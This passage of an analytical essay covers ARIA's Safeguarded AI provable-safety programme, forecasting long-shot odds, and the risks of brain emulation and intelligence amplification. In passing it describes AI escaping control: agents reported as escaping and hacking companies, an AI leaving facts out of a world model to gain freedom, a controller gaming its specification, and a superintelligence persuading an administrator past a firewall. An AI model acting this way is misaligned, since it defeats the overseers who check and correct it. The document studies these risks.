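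Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable general AI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. If a safety property has no proof, they argue, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may well find. This is a good argument about a computer exactly as the axioms describe it. But the violation might be possible only in a world that fits the axioms and isn't ours, in which case the axioms need more detail and the machine may be safe. A real machine can also differ from its description. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware.

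The stronger proposal also needs nearly every maker of powerful chips to take part, since one uncontrolled factory could sell chips that would run any program. It amounts to a worldwide ban, enforced through chips, on AI that hasn't been proved safe, and it would be about as hard to negotiate as the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares want.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The main practical test of provable safety is a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million in funding.

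In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) set out the original plan for a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI operate only within proven limits. AI models of roughly human ability would help experts write the world model and specification, and people would audit every change. Other models would search for proofs. Special training would then turn a leading AI model into a controller whose behaviour the gatekeeper could verify. One sample specification required a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the controller would harm anyone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

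Dalrymple wanted to start with problems that are complicated but well understood, such as balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and planning clinical trials. He hoped to end with a verified system that outperformed existing methods in at least one such area.

Dalrymple's larger hope was political, and this was the part of the programme that could have changed the outcome, since a better grid controller would not save anyone from superintelligence. Suppose scientists agreed that gatekeepers could make it safe to release superhuman AI within 15 years, and could meanwhile deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. In his simple game-theory model, each leading power could then find it in its interest to wait, provided the others did.

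He divided the work into three areas, each of which was an attempt to refute a common objection.

| Original area | Objection to refute | What ARIA did later |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for writing models, specifications and proofs | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Expanded it |
| Machine learning | An AI that provably meets a specification can't compete with one that doesn't | Cancelled it |
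| Applications | Nobody would use such an AI | Moved its focus from physical systems to cybersecurity |

ARIA intended to give £18 million to a non-profit for the machine-learning work. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. One asked why they shouldn't stop immediately, and the agency's chief executive agreed. Dalrymple gave his reasons in a November interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He was giving up a large part of his own design because the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected, and he thought mainstream developers would soon supply many of the abilities he had planned to pay for.

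ARIA then dropped its planned funding call for physical applications. It had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than open-ended chat. That plan assumed that developers might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available, which ARIA said had turned out to be false. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, became director.

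Ammann's new plan appeared in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she confirms that the £18 million went to the tools and says the plan also changed because international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. The programme would instead concentrate on making society harder to attack. It is due to end in late 2027.

By November 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking each product. Dalrymple had suggested a verified firewall as a first demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for signals that once went through dedicated wires, which gives attackers more ways in.

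Some of the earlier work on physical systems continued. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a project to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. It reports that grid operators don't use learned controllers because they lack safety guarantees, which supports Dalrymple's view that there is a market for such guarantees. The project's main outputs so far are a training method and a demonstration that AI data centres could help steady a grid's frequency. Neither is a controller running a real grid with a proof of safety. ARIA has therefore not refuted the second and third objections, and it has largely stopped trying to.

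### Whether the world model is good enough

A sceptic would accept the proof in the grid example but ask where the figure of 0.1 Hz came from. Hatfield-Dodds makes this objection to the whole approach in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains a popular tool for testing software and likes formal verification, but says of the three-part design that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent that time working out which threats are realistic and why.

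Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. This is a fair point against incremental empirical work. A developer who trusts a model because it passed 1,000 tests is assuming that real use will resemble the tests, and may never say so. A regulator can see the 0.1 Hz figure in the grid model and ask for the records behind it.

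They don't promise perfection either. Martinez Suñe, answering another critic, points out that the specification can allow a small probability of harm. Ammann adds that a model can be true without being precise. The grid model doesn't have to predict when anyone will boil a kettle, as long as total demand stays within the range it allows. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat human behaviour the same way, by listing everything people might do and requiring the proof to hold in every case.

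This works for electricity because there is a limit to what customers can do to a grid, but it does not work for conversation. If the world model lets a reader react to a chatbot's message in any way a person might, some of the reactions will be harmful, and the verifier must reject every message. If the model leaves out the harmful reactions, the proof assumes what it was supposed to establish. Ammann accepts that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots and for other problems that depend on what particular individuals do. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration that proved him wrong.

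Dalrymple and colleagues make the more ambitious argument that a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible, because an AI that could carry out a complicated plan to seize control would have to predict the world reliably. But even if the AI could have such a model, the people guarding it might not be able to build one. The AI needs only one plan that works, which it can adjust along the way, while the guards need a model that covers everything the AI might try and that people can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that an accurate, readable model of human behaviour is probably too much to expect, and that such a model would itself be a general AI.

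Biology is nearly as difficult. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI for biochemical design should produce only designs provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann suggests checking each protein in a virus against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pairing could get the virus into a cell, the virus could not infect anyone. She admits that this is too hard at present and would also block some useful gene therapies. The check would miss other dangers, such as bacteria that carry the gene for a toxin.

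In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro answers that a biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences and the proof would show that a machine can make nothing else. This is much more practical because the proof no longer involves any biology, but the board would have to judge each new sequence by ordinary, fallible science.

Specifications have a related weakness. People often replace a vague idea such as harm with something they can measure, and a capable AI may find ways to satisfy the measure while still doing harm, like the controller that cut off the hospital. Ammann would keep specifications modest, using them to rule out particular dangerous states rather than to capture human values as a whole. The programme could then succeed without solving alignment. She also limits the approach to AI that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by thought alone. Yudkowsky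 and Soares worry most about systems beyond that limit, which even complete success might not cover.

### What AI-written proofs changed

Until recently, most of these plans were impractical because proofs took so much work to write. About a decade ago, HACMS, a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that verified software could withstand sustained attack by experts, even when running on a helicopter. But the proofs required an enormous amount of skilled labour, and the effort grew quickly with the size of the system.

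In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose researchers helped build the agents' shared platform. The platform arranged the statements in a tree so that many agents could work on different branches at once, and tracked which theorems depended on which. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job, thinks people can learn a great deal from the result about what they can now formalise, but nothing about mathematics (The Next Web, *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*).

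Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that a computer can check a proof only if every step is written out, including the obvious ones that human authors leave out, and that people had expected formalizing the proof to take years. Dalrymple was evidently right that ARIA didn't need to spend £18 million to get AI that could write difficult proofs.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, though, because the specification already exists. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated formally in one line, but there is no agreed formal statement of "this AI will not harm anyone" for the agents to prove.

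Making proofs easier therefore helps some projects far more than others. Suppose that proofs make up 90% of the work on a verified firewall but only 5% of the work on a system that screens for dangerous DNA, where the rest of the work is finding out what the DNA does. If AI reduces the work needed for proofs to a hundredth, the total work falls by 89% for the firewall and by 5% for the screening system.

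AI can also help with modelling by extracting equations from papers, suggesting specifications and looking for cases in which two versions disagree. But it can't deduce from existing papers what nobody has measured, and the proof checker can't detect a false premise. An AI that wanted more freedom could leave a relevant fact out of the world model and still write a valid proof. Ammann's 2026 plan recognises that trust now rests mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. It also lists as an open question whether leading AI models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. If the AIs that help have to be fairly trustworthy, provable safety depends partly on the incremental work that pessimists expect to fail.

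### Engineering with a smaller aim

Safeguarded AI now looks more like ambitious engineering than a long shot. HACMS showed that verified software can work, AI has made the proofs much easier to produce, and attackers can test each product within weeks. A verified firewall will probably be useful whether or not anyone solves alignment. One might have helped in July 2026, when OpenAI's escaped agents were hacking other companies.

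Hatfield-Dodds thinks better software security would be excellent but is not really an AI safety agenda. Another commenter replied that even a well-aligned AI could be disastrous if a hostile state stole it. Security matters for that reason, but it would have only a limited effect on the danger pessimists have in mind, because a superintelligence that couldn't break through a firewall might persuade the administrator to let it through.

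The original aim of keeping superhuman AI behind gatekeepers until it is safe to release is still a long shot. AI has greatly reduced one obstacle, the labour of writing proofs. But modelling people is still out of reach, and ARIA considers timely international agreement less likely than it did in 2024.

For somebody nearly certain that alignment will fail, these tools may be most valuable for supporting a halt to AI development. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that countries ratified several nuclear treaties partly because they could verify one another's compliance. Ammann suggests proving that a computing cluster has not exceeded an agreed amount of computation, without revealing what it was computing. The specification would require a count of operations and secure hardware to record it, but no model of human psychology or disease.

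## How the odds of a long shot are estimated

Supporters of long shots have no success rates to consult, because nobody has copied a mind, bred a generation of geniuses or kept a superintelligence behind a verified gatekeeper. They can multiply the chances of each step, look at how similar projects turned out, or ask forecasters. Any of these methods can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and an error that large would often change whether a long shot seems worth funding.

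### Multiplying the steps

An April 2026 analysis of whole brain emulation is a good example of multiplication. It measures value in basis points of risk removed per billion dollars. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a $1 billion programme that cut the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 49.99% would score 1. The author estimated that spending $100 million on emulation now would score about 0.3.

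In the scenario behind this figure, developers build AI that can do nearly all human mental work, governments then halt further development, and researchers use the existing AI to finish emulation in about 12 months. Money spent today would shorten those 12 months slightly. The time saved would matter only if the halt collapsed after researchers would have finished with that money but before they would have finished without it.

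| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Time saved by $100 million | 0.3 months |
| Chance that the halt collapses in exactly that gap | 0.3% |
| Chance that emulations offer some safety benefit that nothing cheaper can | 10% |
| Chance of a halt, if they do | 10% |
| Cut in risk if emulations arrive before the halt ends | 10 percentage points, or 1,000 basis points |

The time saved comes from assuming that the whole field will spend about $600 million over ten years, which will save two months in total, and that the extra $100 million earns about 15% of the credit. If the halt collapses at a constant monthly rate h, and the money saves d months out of T, the chance of a collapse in the gap is roughly

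h × d × e^(−hT).

The probability is highest when h is 1/T, at 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or 0.9%. The estimate was lowered to 0.3% because a real halt is unlikely to be exactly that fragile. The same formula gives 0.3% for either a fairly stable halt with a 13% chance of collapsing each year or a very shaky one with a 24% chance each month.

Multiplying the last four inputs gives

0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points,

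or three chances in a million of preventing a catastrophe. Dividing by the cost, $0.1 billion, gives 0.3. The next table shows the score when the chance of a halt or the benefit changes tenfold.

| Chance of a halt | Benefit of 1 point | Benefit of 10 points | Benefit of 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 3 | 30 |

The corners differ by a factor of 10,000. The bottom right one is absurd, since it requires that a halt be certain and that a technology turn certain death into certain survival, but reasonable people could disagree about most of the others.

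Some of the analysis is more reliable than that. It gives $10 million a score of 1.5 and $1 billion a score of 0.05, because $10 million would save 0.15 months and $1 billion only 0.5 months. Both scores use the same chance of a halt and the same benefit, so a mistake in either estimate would change both scores by the same proportion. The conclusion that small grants do much more good per dollar therefore depends only on how fast returns diminish.

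### Too many steps, or too few

Yudkowsky warns against estimating odds by multiplying the probabilities of a series of stages. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%, and he won the nomination.

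In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky blames three habits for estimates that are too low. People forget that each stage's probability should assume the earlier stages went well, which would be surprising news about the world. They overlook ways the event could happen without one of the stages. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look impossible. If someone splits an event with a 90% chance into 24 stages and gives each one 95%, multiplying them gives 29%. To reach 90%, the stages would need to average 99.6%, which sounds overconfident.

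Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* is fairer to Silver. It allows that his 2% estimate for Trump may have been reasonable in advance, since Trump surprised many people. Silver's likelier mistake was assuming that a candidate who had already won four times would still have only an even chance at each remaining stage.

Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman expected revival to mean scanning the brain and running it as software, so this was partly an estimate for emulation. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities did assume the earlier steps had gone well, and that listing steps guards against the usual over-optimism about plans. Businesses use the same method successfully to predict how many potential customers will buy something. A commenter on Yudkowsky's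 post added that the best forecasters in a large prediction project used it all the time.

Kaufman is right that the method is sound, but a business can measure how many people drop out at each step, whereas nobody has data on halts to AI development. He admitted that it is hard to imagine how one's beliefs would change after several surprises in a row.

Multiplying the odds of each step can greatly understate a plan's chance of success when the steps depend on the same event. Suppose emulation needs governments to sign a halt, keep it for long enough and allow a huge computing cluster for the copies, and that each step looks about 10% likely. If the steps are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that a disaster makes governments take AI seriously, and that each step is 80% likely if this happens and 2% likely otherwise. Each step is still about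 10% likely on its own, but the chance of all three is now about 5%, roughly 50 times higher.

The opposite mistake is to leave steps out. The April 2026 analysis has no separate input for the possibility that the copying doesn't work. If the copying had a 30% chance of working, the score would fall from 0.3 to 0.09. The analysis also covers only one route, in which the halt comes after AI is capable enough to do most of the research. An earlier halt would leave emulation needing many more years of work, so funding could save years instead of days. Under the treaty considered earlier, which had a 5% yearly risk of collapse, cutting the wait from 20 years to 12 raised the chance of finishing in time by 18 percentage points. If $1 billion achieved that and the other probabilities stayed the same, it would score 1.8, or 36 times the analysis's own figure for that sum.

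*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes how a list of alternative routes can make an event look more likely than it is. Ten independent routes to survival with a 10% chance each would give a 65% chance that at least one works. If all ten need a halt that has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one works can't exceed 10%.

The same scrutiny applies to pessimists' own forecast. An argument that alignment will fail because two dozen things must all go right the first time also relies on multiplying the odds of each stage, and some of those things may well go right or wrong together.

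### Choosing the comparison

Forecasters often start from the success rate of similar projects. For emulation, they could choose the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the Human Genome Project, which all reached their goals. They could instead choose attempts to simulate a nervous system. OpenWorm has not finished simulating its worm, the Swiss Blue Brain Project did not simulate a whole mouse brain, and the European Union's Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without the simulated human brain its founder had promised.

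A common way to turn such a record into a probability is Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of success after s successes in n attempts as

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

That gives 80% for the first group and 20% for the second. The second is the better comparison because nobody yet knows the rules by which a brain learns, whereas the physicists and engineers of the first two big projects already understood most of the basic science, and the genome project mainly had to scale up a method that worked. People also remember Apollo partly because it succeeded.

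Even a well-chosen comparison with similar projects can't establish the very low odds that matter here. Under Laplace's rule, the estimated chance of success falls to 1% only after 98 failures in a row, and to 0.1% only after 998. No group of similar projects is nearly that large, so anyone who says a programme has a 0.1% chance is relying on an argument about how the programme works, whatever comparisons they cite.

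Track records can also go out of date. Anyone judging provable safety by how slowly people used to write formal proofs would have badly underestimated what AI did in 2026. Skilled forecasters have also underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports on a 2022 tournament with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters," people with excellent forecasting records. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of the gold-level result it achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, but the result is still a reason not to treat a good forecaster's small number as a measurement.

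Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In a survey linked to the tournament, college graduates gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. When researchers asked people from the same sample for odds and gave them examples of rare events, the median was about 1 in 15 million. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one commenter argued that the effect would be smaller for experts and superforecasters, but conceded that there is very little research on forecasting low probabilities. Another pointed out that even half of a gap of six orders of magnitude would be enormous.

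### The best-looking scheme

A funder who estimates the odds of many schemes and backs the most promising one will usually have overestimated that scheme's odds. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even if each estimate is unbiased, because the top-ranked scheme probably owes its rank partly to an error in its favour.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the option with the highest estimate is not underestimated on average. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the one that is truly best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and its true value is no higher than B's, so A's overestimate is at least as large as B's. B's error averages zero, so A's average overestimate can't be negative.

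When ten equally good options are estimated with independent errors that follow a bell curve, the highest estimate is too high by 1.54 standard deviations on average. With three options, it is too high by 0.85. The table shows the typical estimate for the best-looking scheme when every scheme really has a 1% chance of success and the funder's errors follow a bell curve in log odds. A "factor of ten" means that an error of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds by ten.

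| Size of a typical error | Best of 3 | Best of 10 | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 1.8% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Factor of 3 | 2.5% | 5.2% | 8.7% |
| Factor of 10 | 6.7% | 26% | 53% |

If the estimates are rough enough, ten schemes that each have a 1% chance of success will typically include one that seems to have a 26% chance. This bias is smaller if some schemes really are better than others, but it shrinks slowly as the differences grow. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their earlier figures, raising the average overestimate for three options spaced one standard deviation apart from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations.

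If all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, even though its score is wrong. The choice itself can be wrong when a funder compares a speculative scheme with a well-understood one. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated 15 charities with good evidence and 15 speculative ones. The true effects of both kinds had the same spread, but the errors in the speculative estimates were four times as large. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time. Choosing the highest-rated charity with good evidence saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest-rated charity overall.

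Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate back towards what one would have guessed beforehand. The weight on the new estimate is

1/(1 + (spread of errors/spread of true values)²).

Suppose long shots typically have a 0.1% chance of success, and both their true odds and the errors in estimating them vary by a factor of ten. The estimate then gets a weight of one half, so an estimate of 10% moves halfway back to 0.1% in log odds, to about 1%. If the true odds vary by only a factor of three while the errors still vary by a factor of ten, it moves to about 0.24%. This adjustment resembles Yudkowsky's discount on apparent odds, but it also applies to incremental projects and is smaller for projects with better evidence.

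The correction requires two spreads that nobody can observe directly, and titotal accepts that guessing them could add new errors. The charity evaluator GiveWell makes no general correction, but it multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes largely from a single experiment. A commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* worried that a very high score for AI safety research may mostly be a sign that the estimate is unreliable.

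The optimizer's curse, the tendency to overestimate whichever option looks best, is weaker when the estimates share the same errors. Someone who expects superhuman AI later than it will arrive will overrate both brain emulation and reprogenetics, so the mistake needn't change which of the two looks better. It would still make both look better compared with incremental work.

### What a cheap test can buy

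A funder can commit money in stages. Suppose a $1 billion programme has a 1% chance of working and would raise the chance of survival by 40 percentage points if it did. On average, it would raise the chance of survival by 0.4 percentage points. The funder could first pay for a $20 million test that a workable scheme passes 90% of the time and an unworkable one 10% of the time.

Of 1,000 such schemes, ten would work, and nine of those would pass. Of the 990 that would not work, 99 would also pass. A scheme that passes therefore has a 9 in 108, or 8.3%, chance of working. The funder spends the $1 billion only 10.8% of the time, which lowers the average cost to $128 million. The average benefit falls only slightly, to 36 basis points.

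| How the funder proceeds | Basis points per billion dollars |
|---|---|
| No test | 40 |
| Unworkable schemes pass 10% of the time | 281 |
| Unworkable schemes pass 50% of the time | 69 |
| Unworkable schemes pass 90% of the time | 39 |
| As in the second row, but half the schemes that fail carry on anyway | 66 |

If other projects offered 60 basis points per billion dollars, the funder should reject the untested programme and pay for the good test. The last row shows why it helps to agree on a stopping point before the work starts. A team that has spent years on an idea can nearly always explain why a failed test was unfair.

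The obvious tests for brain emulation use small animals. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says that emulating a small animal's brain would help show how much data a model needs, how good the data must be, and which brain structures the model can leave out. A funder could pay for a worm emulation and agree to stop funding the work unless the emulation correctly predicted the effects of stimulating neurons that the builders had not used to fit the model. An independent check of existing polygenic scores could serve the same purpose for reprogenetics. ARIA cancelled its machine-learning grant, which shows that a funder can stop in time.

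Tests also take time. If superhuman AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, waiting two years for a result loses 19% of the benefit, so it can be worth starting some of the slow work while the test runs. Planners can also overestimate the value of a plan with several tests. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that this happens when they choose the best-looking option at every future decision and then add up the expected results.

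The larger limitation is that laboratory tests can resolve only technical questions. A perfect emulation of a fly would provide almost no evidence about whether governments will halt AI development or whether copied scientists could solve alignment. Guesses about these political and strategic questions account for most of the uncertainty in the April 2026 analysis.

### How many powers of ten

Suppose the five inputs to that analysis are each typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction, with independent errors. A factor of three is 0.48 powers of ten, so the combined error is √5 × 0.48, or about 1.07 powers of ten, which is a factor of 12. The true value of the score, estimated at 0.3, then has roughly a two-thirds chance of lying between 0.026 and 3.5. A 95% range would cover more than four powers of ten.

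The average score is also higher than the middle one, because a score that is too high by some factor adds more to the average than a score too low by the same factor takes away. If the five inputs are middle guesses, the average score would be more than ten times the 0.3 they produce, even with every probability kept within its possible range. Multiplying best guesses can therefore undervalue a long shot, although picking the highest of many scores will probably overvalue one.

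If two programmes have independent estimates of this quality and one scores ten times higher, the other still has about a one in four chance of being better. For 95% confidence that the higher-scoring programme is better, its score would have to be about 300 times higher. Comparisons between emulation and reprogenetics are a little more reliable because both depend heavily on a halt, so an error in estimating the chance of a halt partly cancels out.

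Such estimates are precise enough to rule out a scheme that scores hundreds of times worse than the alternative, but not to distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. A long shot worth backing at 1% but not at 0.1% therefore needs a cheap test before anyone spends a billion dollars on it.

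## How a long shot can make things worse

A cheap test limits how much money a funder loses on a scheme that doesn't work. It protects less against damage done by the work itself, such as helping somebody else build dangerous AI sooner. How much that danger should count against a long shot depends on how likely humanity was to survive without the attempt.

### The break-even rule

Let s be the chance of survival without the bet. The bet has a chance p of saving a world that would otherwise be doomed, and a chance h of dooming a world that would otherwise survive. It changes the overall chance of survival by

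(1 − s) × p − s × h,

so it helps only if

p/h > s/(1 − s).

The right-hand side is the odds of survival. If s is 2%, the odds are 1 to 49, and a bet can be 40 times as likely to do harm as good and still satisfy the inequality. If s is 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, and the bet must be more than four times as likely to do good as harm. The table shows how many percentage points each of three bets adds to the chance of survival.

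| Survival without the bet | Saves 1%, dooms 20% | Saves 1%, dooms 1% | Saves 10%, dooms 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.58 | +0.96 | +9.7 |
| 10% | −1.1 | +0.8 | +8.5 |
| 50% | −9.5 | 0 | +2.5 |
| 80% | −15.8 | −0.6 | −2.0 |

Two people can therefore agree completely about what a project would do and still disagree about whether anyone should be allowed to try it. The first bet makes sense only for someone who gives humanity less than about a 4.8% chance, so even someone who gives it a 10% chance should refuse the bet.

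Misjudging s also does more harm in one direction than the other. A pessimist who believes s is 2% when it is really 80% will take the first bet expecting to add 0.58 points, but will remove 15.8. An optimist who makes the opposite mistake and blocks the bet deprives humanity of only 0.58 points. If the pessimist admits even a 4% chance that the optimist is right, her average estimate of s rises to about 5%, and she should decline the bet. Most of the people she would put at risk never agreed to the bet, and many would have thought the world was doing fine.

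### When the most pessimistic person decides

In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. He vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and started Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

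Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give this as a possible example of a more general problem. Several people who all want what is best for everyone can each take some step alone. Each estimates the step's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The person with the highest estimate therefore in effect decides for everyone, and that estimate is probably too high. If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single person goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

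For a dangerous long shot, the person with the highest estimate may just be the one who is most pessimistic about everything else. Take the first bet in the table, and suppose the true chance of survival is 10%, which makes it a bad bet. Ten groups could each make the bet. They agree about p and h, but their estimates of the odds of survival are typically wrong by a factor of three. Each group then has about a 23% chance of putting survival below 4.8%, where the bet looks good, and there is a 93% chance that at least one group does.

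A careful group can correct for this by asking what the bet would be worth if every other group had looked at it and declined. In one version of the model, where true values vary as much as the errors in people's estimates, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that someone acting alone should go ahead on any positive estimate. With two people, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. Groups can also share their evidence or hold a vote. Letting one person decide for everyone would also remove the bias, even if that person were chosen for an irrelevant trait such as height. American microbiologists took a more sensible approach in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they had agreed on safety rules at a conference the following year.

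One objection is that a lot of progress came from people who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives it much more weight, citing Harriet Tubman and the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis. It argues that conformity, punishment and lack of funding already hold dissenters back more than enough. That is a good defence of eccentric research in general, but one reader replied that if the machine gun's inventor hadn't invented it, someone else would have done so slightly later, whereas some inventions may now "end the whole game."

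The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block something good. Pessimists who want a treaty to halt AI development need every leading country to take part, so the most optimistic government could block it.

Most long-shot research is less drastic than the single irrevocable step in the model. Scanning part of a mouse brain, for example, does not commit humanity to anything. But the team may publish what it learns, and publication is irreversible.

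### Half a brain emulation

One critic accepts most of the safety case for whole brain emulation (WBE) and still thinks research towards it is harmful by default. On this view, an accurate copy of a person would be well worth the risk, because the copy might be able to stop dangerous AI. But researchers will learn to reproduce parts of a brain long before they can reproduce a whole one, and AI developers can use those parts.

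A part in this sense could be an accurate long-term model of one neuron, or a tool for making such models, so it need not resemble a mind. An emulation has to get many features of the brain right, and some are far harder to measure than others, so the critic expects years of noisy, partial results. A result has to do something powerful to be much progress towards a human mind, and that power gives others a reason to take it. The critic thinks that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad, and that only solving nearly all of it would be good.

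The break-even rule shows how pessimistic a supporter must be to accept this. Suppose a programme has a 1% chance of full success, which would save 40% of the worlds that were otherwise doomed. It also has a 50% chance of stalling partway, after speeding up AI enough to halve the chance of survival. Then p is 0.4% and h is 25%, more than 60 times as large. The programme lowers the chance of survival even if that chance starts at 2%, though it would be worth trying at 1%.

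A team could try to keep its partial results from being useful to anyone else. It could work in secret, but the critic doubts that such a large, long project could avoid leaks. It could leave out the slow changes by which neurons learn, but the copy might then act like the original for only about 30 seconds, and language models can already do most of what such a copy could. Or it could use machine learning to fill the gaps in what it knows about neurons. But finding something that works is much easier than finding what a human brain does, so each gap filled this way tends to make the system more capable and less human. The team would also have shown AI developers how to do the same.

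A supporter of emulation replied that leaks hardly matter, because companies will build advanced AI anyway if governments don't ban it, and nobody will be able to use what leaks if they do. The first claim seems right at the speed AI is now advancing. The critic answers the second claim by arguing that a ban can control large data centres much more easily than it can control ideas, and that emulation research produces the sort of ideas that would weaken the ban. This is a problem for supporters, because emulation has little chance of arriving in time without a long halt, which is also when its by-products would do the most damage.

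Supporters have a better reply when they question the evidence. The critic concedes that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, and attributes this to neuroscience's limited progress. That could be true, but it means the argument is based on how research should be expected to unfold rather than on any case where it has unfolded that way. The critic also accepts that an emulation project would have little left to give away if another group had already worked out the brain's learning methods but not yet turned them into dangerous AI.

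### Whether mapping the brain is an exception

Some brain research may help alignment more than it helps AI development. Byrnes (2023) argues this about connectomics, the mapping of how neurons connect to one another, in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*. He accepts the critic's main point, because he expects that anyone who understands the brain well enough to emulate it will also understand it well enough to build other brain-like AI, and that somebody will build such AI before anyone emulates a brain.

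His argument depends on his view that the cortex and a few other regions run large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem hold innate drives such as hunger and the instincts behind compassion. A wiring map of the cortex would mostly show what a particular brain had learned, and only indirectly how it learned it. Scientists also already have a lot of data on the cortex. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits that few people have studied closely, so mapping them would add far more. Such a map might help researchers give an AI drives like those that make people kind.

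Institute for Progress' *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* similarly criticises existing maps for leaving out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. One defender of such mapping estimates that the region holding these drives contains a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and that laboratories characterise about ten more each year. At that rate the work would take centuries.

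The critic only partly accepts the exception. Mapping is fairly safe if it doesn't lead to an emulation, but the critic doubts that it would do much for alignment. Part of the disagreement is about how much of a pause in AI development to give up for a better chance of solving alignment. As a rough illustration, the critic would not shorten a 30-year pause to 28 years for an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within ten years. Someone who expects no such pause would be giving up much less. Byrnes's division also implies that funding should go first to maps of the hypothalamus, and that work on how the cortex learns should wait.

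### Faster AI from smarter people

Benson-Tilsen, the leading advocate of human intelligence amplification (HIA), also wrote the fullest list of ways it could backfire. He wrote *HIA and X-risk part 2* to look for anything that might change his mind. He doesn't believe everything on the list, but says some of it gives him pause.

His main worry is about which research cleverer people would speed up most. He separates large training runs that scale up proven methods from conceptual work that looks for new ones. Cleverer people would speed up training runs less, because those depend heavily on money and chips. Conceptual work depends on difficult ideas, and it is also harder to regulate because people can do it on ordinary computers. New laws depend on persuasion, negotiation and the time people need to change their minds, and politicians who are already adults would think no faster than before.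 AI research could therefore outrun the rules meant to contain it.

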